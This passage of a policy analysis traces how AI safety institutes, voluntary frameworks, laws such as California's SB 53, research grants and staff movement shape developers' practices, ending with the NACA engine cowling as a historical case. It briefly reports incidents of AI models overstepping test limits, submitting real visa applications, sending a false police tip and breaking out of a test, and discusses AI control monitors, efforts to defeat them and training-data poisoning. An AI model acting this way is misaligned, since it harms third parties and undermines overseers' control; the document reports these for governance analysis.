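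The table follows four of the British practices through the later documents.

| Practice in the 2023 British document | Company frameworks with it, December 2025 | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set danger thresholds in advance | 9 of 12 | Measurable levels, with at least one that the model hasn't reached | Company describes its thresholds |
| Protect model weights | 11 of 12 | Company must protect them | Company describes its protections |
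| Prepare to pause development | 8 of 12 | Company proceeds only if the risk is acceptable | No duty to pause |
| Label AI-generated material | Not among METR's common elements | Left to other EU rules | Left to another state law |

Companies mostly kept the practices that deal with catastrophic misuse. The nine elements that METR compared do not include labels or audits of training data, although individual companies may still use them.

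### Whether companies kept their word

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies against the July 2023 commitments, which cover six of the nine British processes. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%. The scores are based on what companies had disclosed, so a company with excellent but secret security would score badly. They are therefore a better measure of how much an outsider can check than of how well companies behaved.

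The evidence on safety frameworks is rougher. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a campaign document from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that over two years each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own commitments. ARI advocates federal rules for AI, so its claim should be checked against individual cases. One case, Anthropic's, is solid. METR's December 2025 comparison included Anthropic among the eight companies with conditions for halting development, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause two months later.

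The Seoul pledge led companies to put commitments in writing, but it did much less to achieve the fourth step of the ladder, which is keeping those commitments once they become expensive.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. The voluntary Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025, gives them a structured way to show that they comply. According to AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models*, an unofficial guide, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed by August 2025 and Meta had declined. Meta therefore has to show compliance in some other way.

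The Code covers much of the same ground as the company frameworks, most of which came first, but its drafters closed some gaps. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had published frameworks without capability thresholds. Signatories to the Code must define measurable risk levels, including at least one that their model hasn't reached. Without this requirement, a company could set only thresholds that its model had already passed, leaving none to trigger a stronger response. Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators for the riskiest models, with some exceptions.

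European regulators thus took a practice that companies had developed themselves and made it harder to satisfy in name only. This is probably easier than creating a new rule, because companies can hardly claim that a practice they have already advertised is impossible.

### California's SB 53

Research requested by a government had a clearer role in California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, and asked outside experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* proposed an approach called "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check what they disclose. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), traces the design of SB 53 to that advice. The law therefore took much of its structure from the experts and much of its content from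 the companies' existing frameworks.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable, but the company still chooses what to promise. It can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after the law took effect.

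The fine is also small, and would close only $1 million of the $8 million gap that led the company in the earlier invented example to turn down a filter. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 alone is about $489 million, far more than the gap.

Regulators may also learn less from incident reports than they hope. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. A company could meet the reporting deadline and still be unable to explain what happened.

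### Legal force from a voluntary document

A voluntary technical document can gain legal force. One example is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023 at Congress's request. It is a general guide to finding, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems and to deciding who in an organization is responsible for them.

Public research can enter law when a statute refers to a publicly funded document. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, bans certain harmful uses of AI, such as systems intended to incite people to harm themselves. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defense if it substantially follows NIST's companion guide for generative AI or a similar recognized framework. NIST has no power to compel companies in Texas, but whether a company followed its guide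 can affect the outcome of a case there.

SB 53 refers to standards more loosely, requiring developers to describe how they take account of national and international standards and the industry's accepted best practice. This clause could matter more as more good standards and guidance are published. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that the institutes are well placed to help write such standards because they have both technical staff and a government's ability to bring people together. In July 2026, a ten-member international network of these institutes completed its first guidance on evaluating AI, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

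A government can also require the practice from companies that sell to it. In September 2023, Governor Newsom ordered California's agencies to write guidelines for buying generative AI, based partly on the NIST framework. Such requirements affect only companies that want the contract. A small supplier to state governments may have little choice but to accept them, but a leading developer can refuse, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon's terms.

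The third way is through courts and insurers. Someone who sues for negligence usually has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and a respected public document can help a judge decide what a careful company would have done. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled about bereavement fares. The tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but it didn't measure the airline against any technical standard. A claim about a sabotaged software project would be much harder to decide without one.

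In 2025 a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company introduced a standard for AI agents that draws on the NIST framework. The company connects insurance to audits against that standard. Its customers are businesses that sell or use agents, so this is little evidence of whether an insurer could influence a company like OpenAI.

The NIST framework may also be poorly suited to assessing the most advanced models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that existing risk-management standards were designed for narrower systems and often don't fit the newer practices of leading developers. If so, a developer could follow an established standard carefully and still miss the most important risks.

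### The UK institute's October post

On October 12, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute set out the technical practices it considers most urgent. It argued that AI progress had outpaced several existing methods of managing risk, especially because dangers now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model. The institute said it did not want to mandate requirements, but hoped that the practices it develops with companies could later inform formal technical standards. Such standards can then gain force in the ways just described.

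This plan is cautious and will take time. Hersey (2025) reports in *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'* that the institute's director had already warned in March 2025 against expecting mature AI standards while developers were looking ahead to far more disruptive technology.

OpenAI had taken a firmer line two weeks before the institute's post. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's long-term aim is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough. It is very hard to say who influenced whom. The institute had been publishing work on safety cases since 2024, but nuclear power and aviation used them long before that, and OpenAI's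 own agents had just broken out of a test.

### The October incident-reporting demand

The US government acted more forcefully that same month. One of Anthropic's models was supposed to fill in a practice visa form during a test. The form failed to load, so the model found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August. Anthropic reported this to the government on October 8. Separately, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and Anthropic didn't notice until late September, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

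On October 9 the White House's new task force told AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to repair any harm. The task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, according to an Axios report cited by Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. Its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called it a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over developers.

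The legal basis for this duty is doubtful. Under American law, a task force can impose a duty on private companies only if the Constitution or Congress gives it the power, and Aydogan mentions no statute. By contrast, when the Biden administration ordered developers in 2023 to report safety tests of their largest models, it relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents some control over industry. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

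Officials discussed no new laws or rules at the task force's first formal meeting, on October 15, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. They put Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, in charge of building a reporting system and began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling the government's approach.

The next day, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which describes ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The ninth is notifying the government. Within a week, the government had described reporting as both an obligation and a choice. A company may still comply, since officials control access to some models and can create other difficulties for it, but a court would probably want something more definite.

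The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, and so breaches limits its operator had set. The definition excludes cases where an outsider tricks the agent into misbehaving. The agencies also define near-misses, which could reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt.

The agencies recommend telling agents clearly what is out of bounds, restricting their network access and monitoring them for unexpected activity. The UK institute's July tests lacked all three precautions. The institute's incident report may well have contributed to these recommendations, but the agencies could have learned the same lessons from similar accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

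### What developers must do now

By December 2026 developers faced a mixture of real duties, promises and demands.

| Source | Status | Main requirement | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties began in August 2025; fines became possible in August 2026 under the Act's timetable | Test the largest models, manage serious risks and report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
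| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Report incidents within 72 hours, among other duties | State fines |
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | Publish a framework and keep to it | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | None |
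| White House incident demand | Legal basis unclear | Report and repair incidents immediately | None stated |

Trump and six AI companies signed the accord on September 29, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) quotes the administration's description of the accord in its title. A moral commitment can matter to a chief executive who has to face the president again, but no court can enforce it.

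Illinois has also adopted a framework similar to California's. The state and European rules differ in places. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that whistleblower protections are common but missing from both the RAISE Act and the Seoul commitments. The omission is odd because an employee may be the only person who knows that a company has ignored its own framework.

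### The case for voluntary standards

People who favor voluntary standards can argue that a law might have become outdated quickly. In 2023 most governments were thinking about tests before release. A law from that year could easily have required only those tests, and it would not have covered the incidents of 2026, which happened while companies and institutes were still training or testing their models. Agencies can revise a voluntary guide in weeks, and a company can ignore a bad recommendation with little harm to anyone. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* makes a related point about Britain, where experts disagree about which risks are most pressing and which binding requirements would address them.

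Strict rules could also shut out smaller firms or make American companies less competitive, as RAND notes in its study of security for advanced AI. SB 53 is less likely to shut out small firms because it puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

A better argument against mandatory reporting is that it could make reports less candid. Hoefer points out that a full incident report may show what failed and when engineers knew about it, which a plaintiff or prosecutor could use against the company. A company under a strict legal duty might therefore have its lawyers write the report and leave out the useful parts. But lawmakers could address this by limiting how courts use such reports, and a purely voluntary system doesn't protect companies from lawsuits either.

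### The case for binding ones

The main argument for binding rules is that companies tend to break voluntary promises when they are hardest to keep. Anthropic, for example, dropped its commitment to pause, and a law that also made its competitors wait would have removed some of the pressure to do so. Eight of the 20 companies that signed the voluntary commitments at Seoul didn't produce a document that METR counted, although writing one is surely easier than following it.

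ARI adds that no existing or proposed US law required developers' safety practices to be adequate for the risks. Under SB 53, a company that fully follows a weak plan is in a better legal position than one that usually follows an excellent plan, which could encourage developers to promise less.

The case for binding rules seems stronger for reporting incidents, keeping evidence and letting evaluators see a model than for setting thresholds and test methods. Those three duties don't depend on anyone knowing the right danger threshold for biology, so a law on them is unlikely to go out of date quickly. Thresholds and test methods change much faster, and lawmakers would do better to leave them to documents that technical bodies can revise. The EU divides its rules roughly this way, with a fixed Act and a Code that can change.

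### Proposals to give evaluators legal powers

In August 2026, ARI (2026) proposed minimum federal safety standards for a handful of the largest developers, with independent government assurance that the developers meet them. A company that complied would also satisfy any equivalent or less demanding state requirement. The proposal would give federal officials regular, confidential information about how far companies had automated their own AI research. DiMolfetta (2026) covered that subject in October in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. Outsiders can't get this information by testing a finished model, so evaluators would gain much more from a power to require it than from another voluntary agreement.

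OpenAI has published its own blueprint, which proposes strengthening the US center and making it the government's main body for evaluating advanced models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy research group, objected that the blueprint presents a sequence of steps as a list of obligations, and that important steps depend on others OpenAI doesn't mention. For example, a requirement to pass a government test is of little use until the government has enough staff to run the test, and the center is still small.

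Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress, not the states, should control a technology so central to national security. A national law would give developers one set of rules, and federal evaluators might use classified intelligence that a state office can't get. But if Congress replaced the state laws with something weaker, developers would be freed from duties they already have.

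Britain has more evaluators but less definite plans. The governing Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but in November 2026 the AI Security Institute still had no power to demand a model from a developer. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. One difficulty is that a legal power could change how companies treat the institute's staff. Developers now give them prototypes and internal rules partly because they want to learn about dangers in their own software. If the same staff could also block a release, a company might hand over only what the law required. Parliament could reduce this problem by letting the institute demand a model and leaving any punishment to a separate regulator.

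## Research grants and the movement of staff

A grant usually takes longer to affect a developer than a test or a law does. The researcher may need a year or two to get a result, and someone at a company then has to notice it, check it on a much larger model and decide it's worth using. Knowledge can travel faster when people change jobs, because a scientist who moves from an AI company to a government institute can start advising officials in the first week.

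### The Alignment Project

The UK institute's largest grant program is the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control. It opened in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 its funding had grown to £27 million and the institute had picked 60 projects from more than 800 applications, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The program also offers computing time and advice from the institute's alignment researchers, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

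The projects have little in common apart from their aim. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language people can read. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives shape an AI system's behavior. Their work includes memory, since a designer can make an AI system forget something on purpose. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. The optimizer's behavior follows a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce.

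These researchers have had less than a year, so it is too early to expect much from them. There may also be a gap before anyone joins them. In February AISI said applications for a second round would open in the summer, but by August it thought a similar program was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

### Other grant programs

The institute's first grants, the Systemic Safety Grants, funded research on what happens when hospitals, banks and power grids come to depend on AI. The institute ran them with EPSRC and Innovate UK, public funders of research and innovation. C2D3's *AI Safety Institute*, a notice to Cambridge researchers, describes seed grants of £200,000 for 12 months, with larger awards to follow. The institute announced 20 winners in April 2025. The grant-listing site Granted AI puts the first phase at £4 million of a planned £8.5 million, which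 matches 20 grants of £200,000.

The institute's £5 million Challenge Fund opened in March 2025. AISI's *Grants* says that proposals should be for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This is the right condition, but every applicant has an incentive to say they meet it.

In the US, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much university research, started a program called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023. NSF wrote in the call for proposals that safe systems have to withstand extreme events and be monitored for unsafe behavior. It announced the first $10.9 million that October. The trade publication ExecutiveGov counted 11 projects, several of them on reinforcement learning. NSF has since archived the program. In 2026 the agency was planning a new one, AI Forge, with the military research agency DARPA. Granted AI expected it to give universities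 about $750,000 to $3 million per project, for up to a year.

The biggest program of all is Safeguarded AI, run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Parliament created to fund risky research.

| Program | Money | Awards | Aim | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (UK-led) | £27 million | 60 projects, February 2026 | Make AI systems follow human intent | No similar round likely this year |
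| Systemic Safety Grants (UK) | About £4 million in the first phase | 20 projects, April 2025 | Protect services that depend on AI | Closed to applications |
| Safeguarded AI (UK) | £59 million | Several rounds since 2024 | Prove mathematically that AI-made systems are safe | Runs until the end of 2027 |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | $10.9 million in first awards | 11 projects, October 2023 | Build learning systems with high confidence in their safety | Archived |

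### Public and private shares

The Alignment Project has both public and private funding. Its backers include the British, Canadian and Australian institutes, several public research funders, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, and some charities and investors. AISI itemizes only OpenAI's contribution, which is £5.6 million, or 21% of the total. The public share is therefore at most £21.4 million, and probably a good deal less. That figure includes an unspecified amount from Canada, which takes part through its AI Safety Institute and the research organization CIFAR.

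OpenAI and Anthropic are helping to pay for research into problems with their own products. This may lead them to follow the results more closely. They might also steer the program away from awkward subjects, although the institute says that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the final proposals.

The American program also mixed public and private money. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for researchers. If all of it went into the first awards, other sources supplied only $5.9 million of the $10.9 million. But NSF may have spread the grant over two rounds, since a second deadline followed in January 2024. Safeguarded AI is a simpler case because ARIA gets its money from the government.

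Private donors can now outspend all of these programs. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has promised up to $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit for alignment research. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base grant and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs. The base grant is about three times the size of the whole Alignment Project. Resolution's grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, while an applicant to the Challenge Fund could wait up to ten weeks for a decision on £200,000.

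### From a paper to a product

The Stanford optimizer is a good example of how many steps lie between funding an idea and a developer using it. The researchers first have to show, on models they can afford, that it works as the theory predicts. The grant pays for tests at what AISI calls meaningful scale, but a university can't train anything close to a leading commercial model, so somebody with far more computing power has to repeat the result on a large one. A developer's engineers then have to become interested enough to try it alongside their current optimizer. The company would risk an expensive training run on it only after those trials.

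Silverstein and Ganguli are also testing whether a change to the model's design makes training with their optimizer faster. If it does, a developer might adopt the optimizer to save money and get more predictable training as well. Under the decision rule, the safety benefit would then have a negative cost. The economists' work on incentives doesn't offer developers a similar saving. LawZero is developing a whole new kind of AI system, which a developer can't simply add to a product it already sells.

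Resolution wrote in its launch announcement that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet changed how developers build their largest models. Its founders were arguing for a big new organization, so they had reason to stress the failures of small ones. But their explanation is plausible. Small groups lack the engineers and computing power to test ideas at scale, and developers may refuse to share their best models with anyone who can't keep them secure. Groups that exchange ideas only every six months will also complete few rounds of improvement if the technology changes completely within a few years.

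Research findings can reach a developer sooner if it takes part in the research. In October 2025 the AI Security Institute published a study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The study suggested that attackers could corrupt a model more easily than researchers had believed by tampering with its training data. Anthropic already knew the result from working on the study, but that doesn't mean it changed its training in response.

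The control monitor is the closest example of a publicly funded method that developers adopted. AI control is a set of safety measures designed to work even if the model is trying to get around them. One such measure is an asynchronous monitor, which reviews what an AI agent has done without making the agent wait for approval of each step. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, wrote *Reflections on AISI* as he was leaving in 2026. He recalls that no developer had any control measures in place when the institute began studying them, so its researchers had to simulate the defenses themselves, with one team building them and another attacking.

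In April 2025 the institute published a paper on evaluating control measures. It followed this with a free software library for control experiments in October and a stress test of asynchronous monitors for coding agents in December. By the time Irving wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic had deployed asynchronous monitors. In July 2026 the institute reported on its attempts to defeat the monitors that AI companies use internally.

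The order of events is consistent with the institute having influenced the companies, but Irving doesn't claim that it caused the change. Both companies had their own research teams and agents doing a growing share of their work, so they already had good reason to want a monitor. A company document that cited the institute's experiments as a reason for the monitor's design would settle much of the question. The companies' willingness to let the institute attack their monitors is better evidence than the timing, because it means they found its expertise useful. Even so, the institute's own staff did this research, and it is hard to find a grant-funded method that has got as far.

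### A program the developers didn't need

The original plan for Safeguarded AI was much more ambitious. ARIA wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees of safety. It wanted this to persuade the world that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

Suppose an AI system is going to balance a power grid. Engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification, such as an upper limit on the probability of a blackout. The AI proposes a controller, together with a certificate, a mathematical object that proves the controller meets the specification. A small program that people have good reason to trust then checks the certificate. The controller goes into service only if the certificate passes.

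The method works because a certificate can be very hard to find but easy to check. A classic example is a Lyapunov function, which shrinks as a system settles, like the energy of a slowing pendulum. Suppose a system's distance x from its safe state halves at every step, and V = x². After one step V is x²/4, which is smaller than x² unless x is already zero. V therefore shrinks from any starting point, and the system always moves back toward its safe state. A tester could try a thousand starting points and miss a dangerous one, but this proof covers them all. An AI can search for such functions in systems far too complicated for a person, and people need to trust only the checker, not the AI. They still have to make sure that the model and the specification are right.

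In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA stopped a competition to choose a team to develop specialized AI for writing these proofs. It moved £18 million, almost a third of the program's budget, to building tools. David Dalrymple, who then directed the program, says in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had come to think it more likely than not that no applicant would win. General-purpose models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire the necessary skills anyway.

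It then canceled a planned call for demonstrations in physical systems and turned toward cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and the new director, Ammann, set out her version of the plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. She wrote that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the program would concentrate on making society more resilient.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains why the original idea failed. The program had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, in which case a gatekeeper could have let hospitals and power companies benefit from models too dangerous to release. Instead, developers sold access to very capable general-purpose models directly and had little use for a gatekeeper.

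The method also suits some products much better than others. Engineers can write down the safe limits of a power grid, but nobody knows how to write a complete specification for a chatbot that answers questions about anything. Some of the funded work was also far from anything a developer could install. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the program's theory strand was meant to produce a roughly dissertation-length definition of mathematical languages.

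The people closest to using the research are in other industries. One team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and is now developing tools with industrial partners. Computer security also has an encouraging precedent. A decade ago, DARPA's HACMS program produced software with mathematical proofs of correctness, and the software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter.

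AI developers may still use the tools, which ARIA plans to give away. Dalrymple thought companies would want hard verification problems for training their models, because a model can fool tests more easily than it can fool a proof checker. Training on these problems would change what developers do, though they might do it mainly to get models that write better software.

ARIA was probably right to stop the competition, and a funder that never cancels anything is unlikely to be taking enough risks. But every grant program in this field could run into the same difficulty, because the funder of a three-year project has to guess which problems the companies won't have solved for themselves by the time it ends.

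### Researchers who change employers

Irving's career followed most of the routes by which people carry knowledge between companies and public bodies. He led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's judgments of its answers and which is now the standard way to align commercial models. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving writes that he moved to government because coordination was important and had too few resources. Within days of his arrival in April 2024, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul commitments. He was well placed to do this because he had worked at two of the companies that signed them.

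By February 2024 the institute had also recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford and taken on 23 new researchers. By May it had more than 30 researchers, about a third of the number it has now.

It managed this while paying less than the private sector, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note. Pay at ARIA is a rough guide to what a specialized public body can offer. ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26* (2026) records staff costs of £10.4 million and 86 employees at the end of the year, or about £121,000 each. That figure covers all staff, not only scientists, and includes employer costs on top of salaries. Resolution says it pays well above what universities and nonprofits usually offer but won't match the shares a leading developer can give. So the institute now has to compete with well-funded charities as well as the companies.

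AISI lost some of that competition in 2026, when Irving left to found Resolution with at least two colleagues from the institute's alignment team and more to follow. He gave family reasons for returning to California and said he would continue to advise the institute. The alignment team had run the Alignment Project, and the second round that AISI had promised for that summer didn't open. AISI hasn't said that the departures were the reason, but losing the people who ran the first round probably made it harder to open a second.

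The institute was still looking for senior people in October, when AISI's *Current openings at AI Security Institute* listed eight openings, including an invitation to potential research directors. DSIT has set up a unit to bring leading AI specialists into government, but still counted a shortage of digital skills among its main risks.

Whether such a move drains public capacity depends a lot on where the person goes. Resolution intends to publish its work by default, so other researchers and governments can use most of it. Its founders chose not to join a developer partly because they wanted to be free to raise the alarm if alignment turned out to be very difficult. The British public sector has lost some experienced staff, but a charity is now paying them to do similar work.

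A graduate student who joins a developer after spending three years on a publicly funded method would understand the method better than anyone the company already employs, and could try it on a model that no university has. This may well be the best way to get a method adopted, since the company gains both the idea and someone who knows how to use it. But the company might assign the new employee to something else and keep the results secret, and the university would then have to find another student.

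Grants to universities also pay for training researchers, even when the funded project produces nothing useful. Resolution doesn't plan to hire people who still need a lot of supervision, and admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers. If every organization with money wants researchers who are already trained, someone else has to pay to train them.

### Should the institute fund research?

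Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the institute should use its technical staff, whom they consider its most critical asset, for work that nobody else can do. They give "becoming a research funder" as an example of what to avoid. The institute had already run three grant programs when they made this argument.

The Alignment Project probably takes up a modest amount of the institute's staff time. As an illustration with invented hours, suppose two people each spent an hour on every one of the 800 applications, someone spent 10 hours with each of the 101 shortlisted teams, and each of the 60 winners got an hour of advice a week for 46 weeks. The total is 1,600 + 1,010 + 2,760 = 5,370 hours, or a little over three people working full time for a year. That is about 3% of the institute's technical staff, but it could seriously distract the much smaller alignment team from research.

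In return, a few people helped to direct £27 million, much of it from other organizations. Irving makes the best case for spending it outside the companies. When he left DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside a developer, where researchers have the best models, but he now thinks he was wrong. Safety teams at AI companies tend to pursue a narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and those strategies may not be enough. Grants can pay for other strategies. They also don't depend on early access to models, so the White House's request in September 2026 couldn't have interrupted them.

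However, another body could handle the money. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the institute bring in ARIA for the verification research they recommend. The institute would advise on priorities and lend its experts. ARIA spent £152 million in 2025–26, more than twice the institute's annual budget, and it already has staff who manage contracts. ARIA and the institute signed a collaboration agreement in July 2025.

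This seems the better arrangement, as long as the institute has a real say in what ARIA funds. ARIA had to cancel part of Safeguarded AI because models improved faster than it expected. The institute's testers might have seen sooner which projects the companies were about to make unnecessary.

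## Public research that industry adopted: aircraft, encryption and car safety

AI safety institutes have existed for only about three years, so it is too early to tell whether developers will keep the changes they have made. Three public research bodies with much longer histories, which worked on aircraft engines, encryption and car crashes, changed their industries with little or no power to give orders. These cases were chosen because they succeeded, so they can show how public research spreads but not how often.

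### A question from the manufacturers

Congress created the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the predecessor of NASA, in 1915 to study the problems of flight "with a view to their practical solution". NACA sold no aircraft and couldn't tell manufacturers how to build theirs. Its most famous early success was a cowling, a metal engine cover.

Many American aircraft of the 1920s had radial engines, whose cylinders stick out in a ring around the crankshaft so that passing air can cool them. The exposed cylinders also caused a lot of drag. A cover would smooth the airflow, but designers assumed that a fully covered engine would overheat.

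Aircraft makers probably asked NACA twice to study engine cowlings, at its annual conferences in May 1926 and May 1927 at Langley, its laboratory in Virginia. Hansen's *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling* gives the 1926 date. *Drag and Cooling with Various Forms of Cowling for a "Whirlwind" Engine* (1928), by Weick, the engineer who ran the tests, gives the 1927 date. According to NASA's *Working with Industry, 1926-1930*, the makers raised the subject both times, and NACA put it aside in 1926 because the wind tunnel it needed wasn't finished. The Navy had also asked for help with the cowling of one of its fighters.

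NACA sent its draft test program to the manufacturers and adopted several of their suggestions. The manufacturers had therefore helped design the experiment and were already waiting for the results, which they would have to use. An AI safety institute more often chooses a risk to study itself and then has to interest the developer in its findings.

### Tests at full size

Langley's new wind tunnel, powered by two submarine diesel engines, was the largest in the world. Its opening was 20 feet across, so Weick's team could test a real engine on a full-size fuselage instead of a scale model. They planned to test ten cowling arrangements, from no cowling to a fully enclosed engine, and reported first on the seven they had tried on a cabin fuselage.

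Each cowling had to keep the engine about as cool as it would be with no cover, at full throttle in an 80-mile-an-hour wind. If a cowling failed, the team altered it and tried again. During testing, one piston failed and a hole opened in the head of another cylinder. The complete cowling passed only after the team widened the opening at the front, moved the slot where air came out, and added metal plates to steer air toward the hottest parts.

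| Front of the fuselage | Drag at 100 mph |
|---|---|
| No engine, rounded nose | 40 lb |
| Bare engine | 125 lb |
| Best conventional cowling | 106 lb |
| Complete cowling, before the changes for cooling | 64 lb |
| Complete cowling, after the changes | 75 lb |

The bare engine added 85 pounds of drag, and the complete cowling removed 50 of them, or about 60%. Later accounts sometimes misreport this as the reduction in overall drag, which Defense Media Network's *NACA Beginnings* puts at as much as 60%. In Weick's tests, the drag of the engine and fuselage together fell by 40%, not counting the wings.

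Weick predicted that the cowling would add about 8 miles per hour to the speed of a typical cabin plane flying at 125. The team then put it on a Curtiss Hawk, a small biplane borrowed from the Army, and the plane's speed rose from 118 to 137 miles per hour. Later tunnel tests help explain the larger gain, since the complete cowling's advantage was more than twice as great on a smaller, open-cockpit fuselage. The cowling also raised the top speed of a Lockheed Air Express from 157 to 177 miles per hour, and in February 1929 that plane flew from Los Angeles to New York in a record 18 hours and 13 minutes.

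### How the cowling spread

NACA was circulating blueprints to manufacturers by the end of 1927 and published its results in November 1928. It told the press that manufacturers could fit the cowling for about $25 a plane and that the industry might save more than $5 million a year, which was more than Congress had given NACA since its founding. The savings estimate may be too generous, since NACA wanted a larger budget, but manufacturers didn't need it to make their decision, because a $25 cowling gave them a faster airplane to sell. According to NASA, manufacturers around the world adopted the cowling almost universally in the 1930s.

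The Martin B-10 bomber is the clearest case, because the manufacturer acted on a public researcher's specific advice and the result was easy to measure. The plane originally had the Townend ring, a competing British design that went around the cylinders without enclosing the engine. George Lewis, NACA's director of research, told the manufacturer, Glenn Martin, that the bomber would fly faster and land more slowly with NACA's cowling. Martin made the change, the top speed rose from 195 to 225 miles per hour, and the Army bought more than 100 of the planes. Hansen suspects that the cowling is why Martin won the contract over Boeing, whose bomber kept the ring.

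On a three-engined Fokker, the cowling helped the engine in the nose but did nothing for the two under the wings. Weick's team then tried 21 positions for a wing engine and found that the best was directly in line with the wing. NACA shared this result confidentially with the American military and manufacturers, giving them a lead of several months over European companies. After 1932, nearly all American transport planes and bombers had their engines in roughly that position.

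### Who else deserves credit

Perhaps the industry would soon have had good cowlings anyway. The basic idea dated from the First World War, and some people at Lockheed claimed that NACA had based its design on the company's own Vega. Hubert Townend was developing his ring cowling at Britain's National Physical Laboratory at the same time. NASA says that Townend published first, but *Taste in Engine Cowlings* (1934), in the British journal *Aircraft Engineering*, says the journal printed NACA's results in March 1929 and heard rumors of the ring soon afterward. The rivalry led to years of patent suits, although NACA had chosen not to patent its own design.

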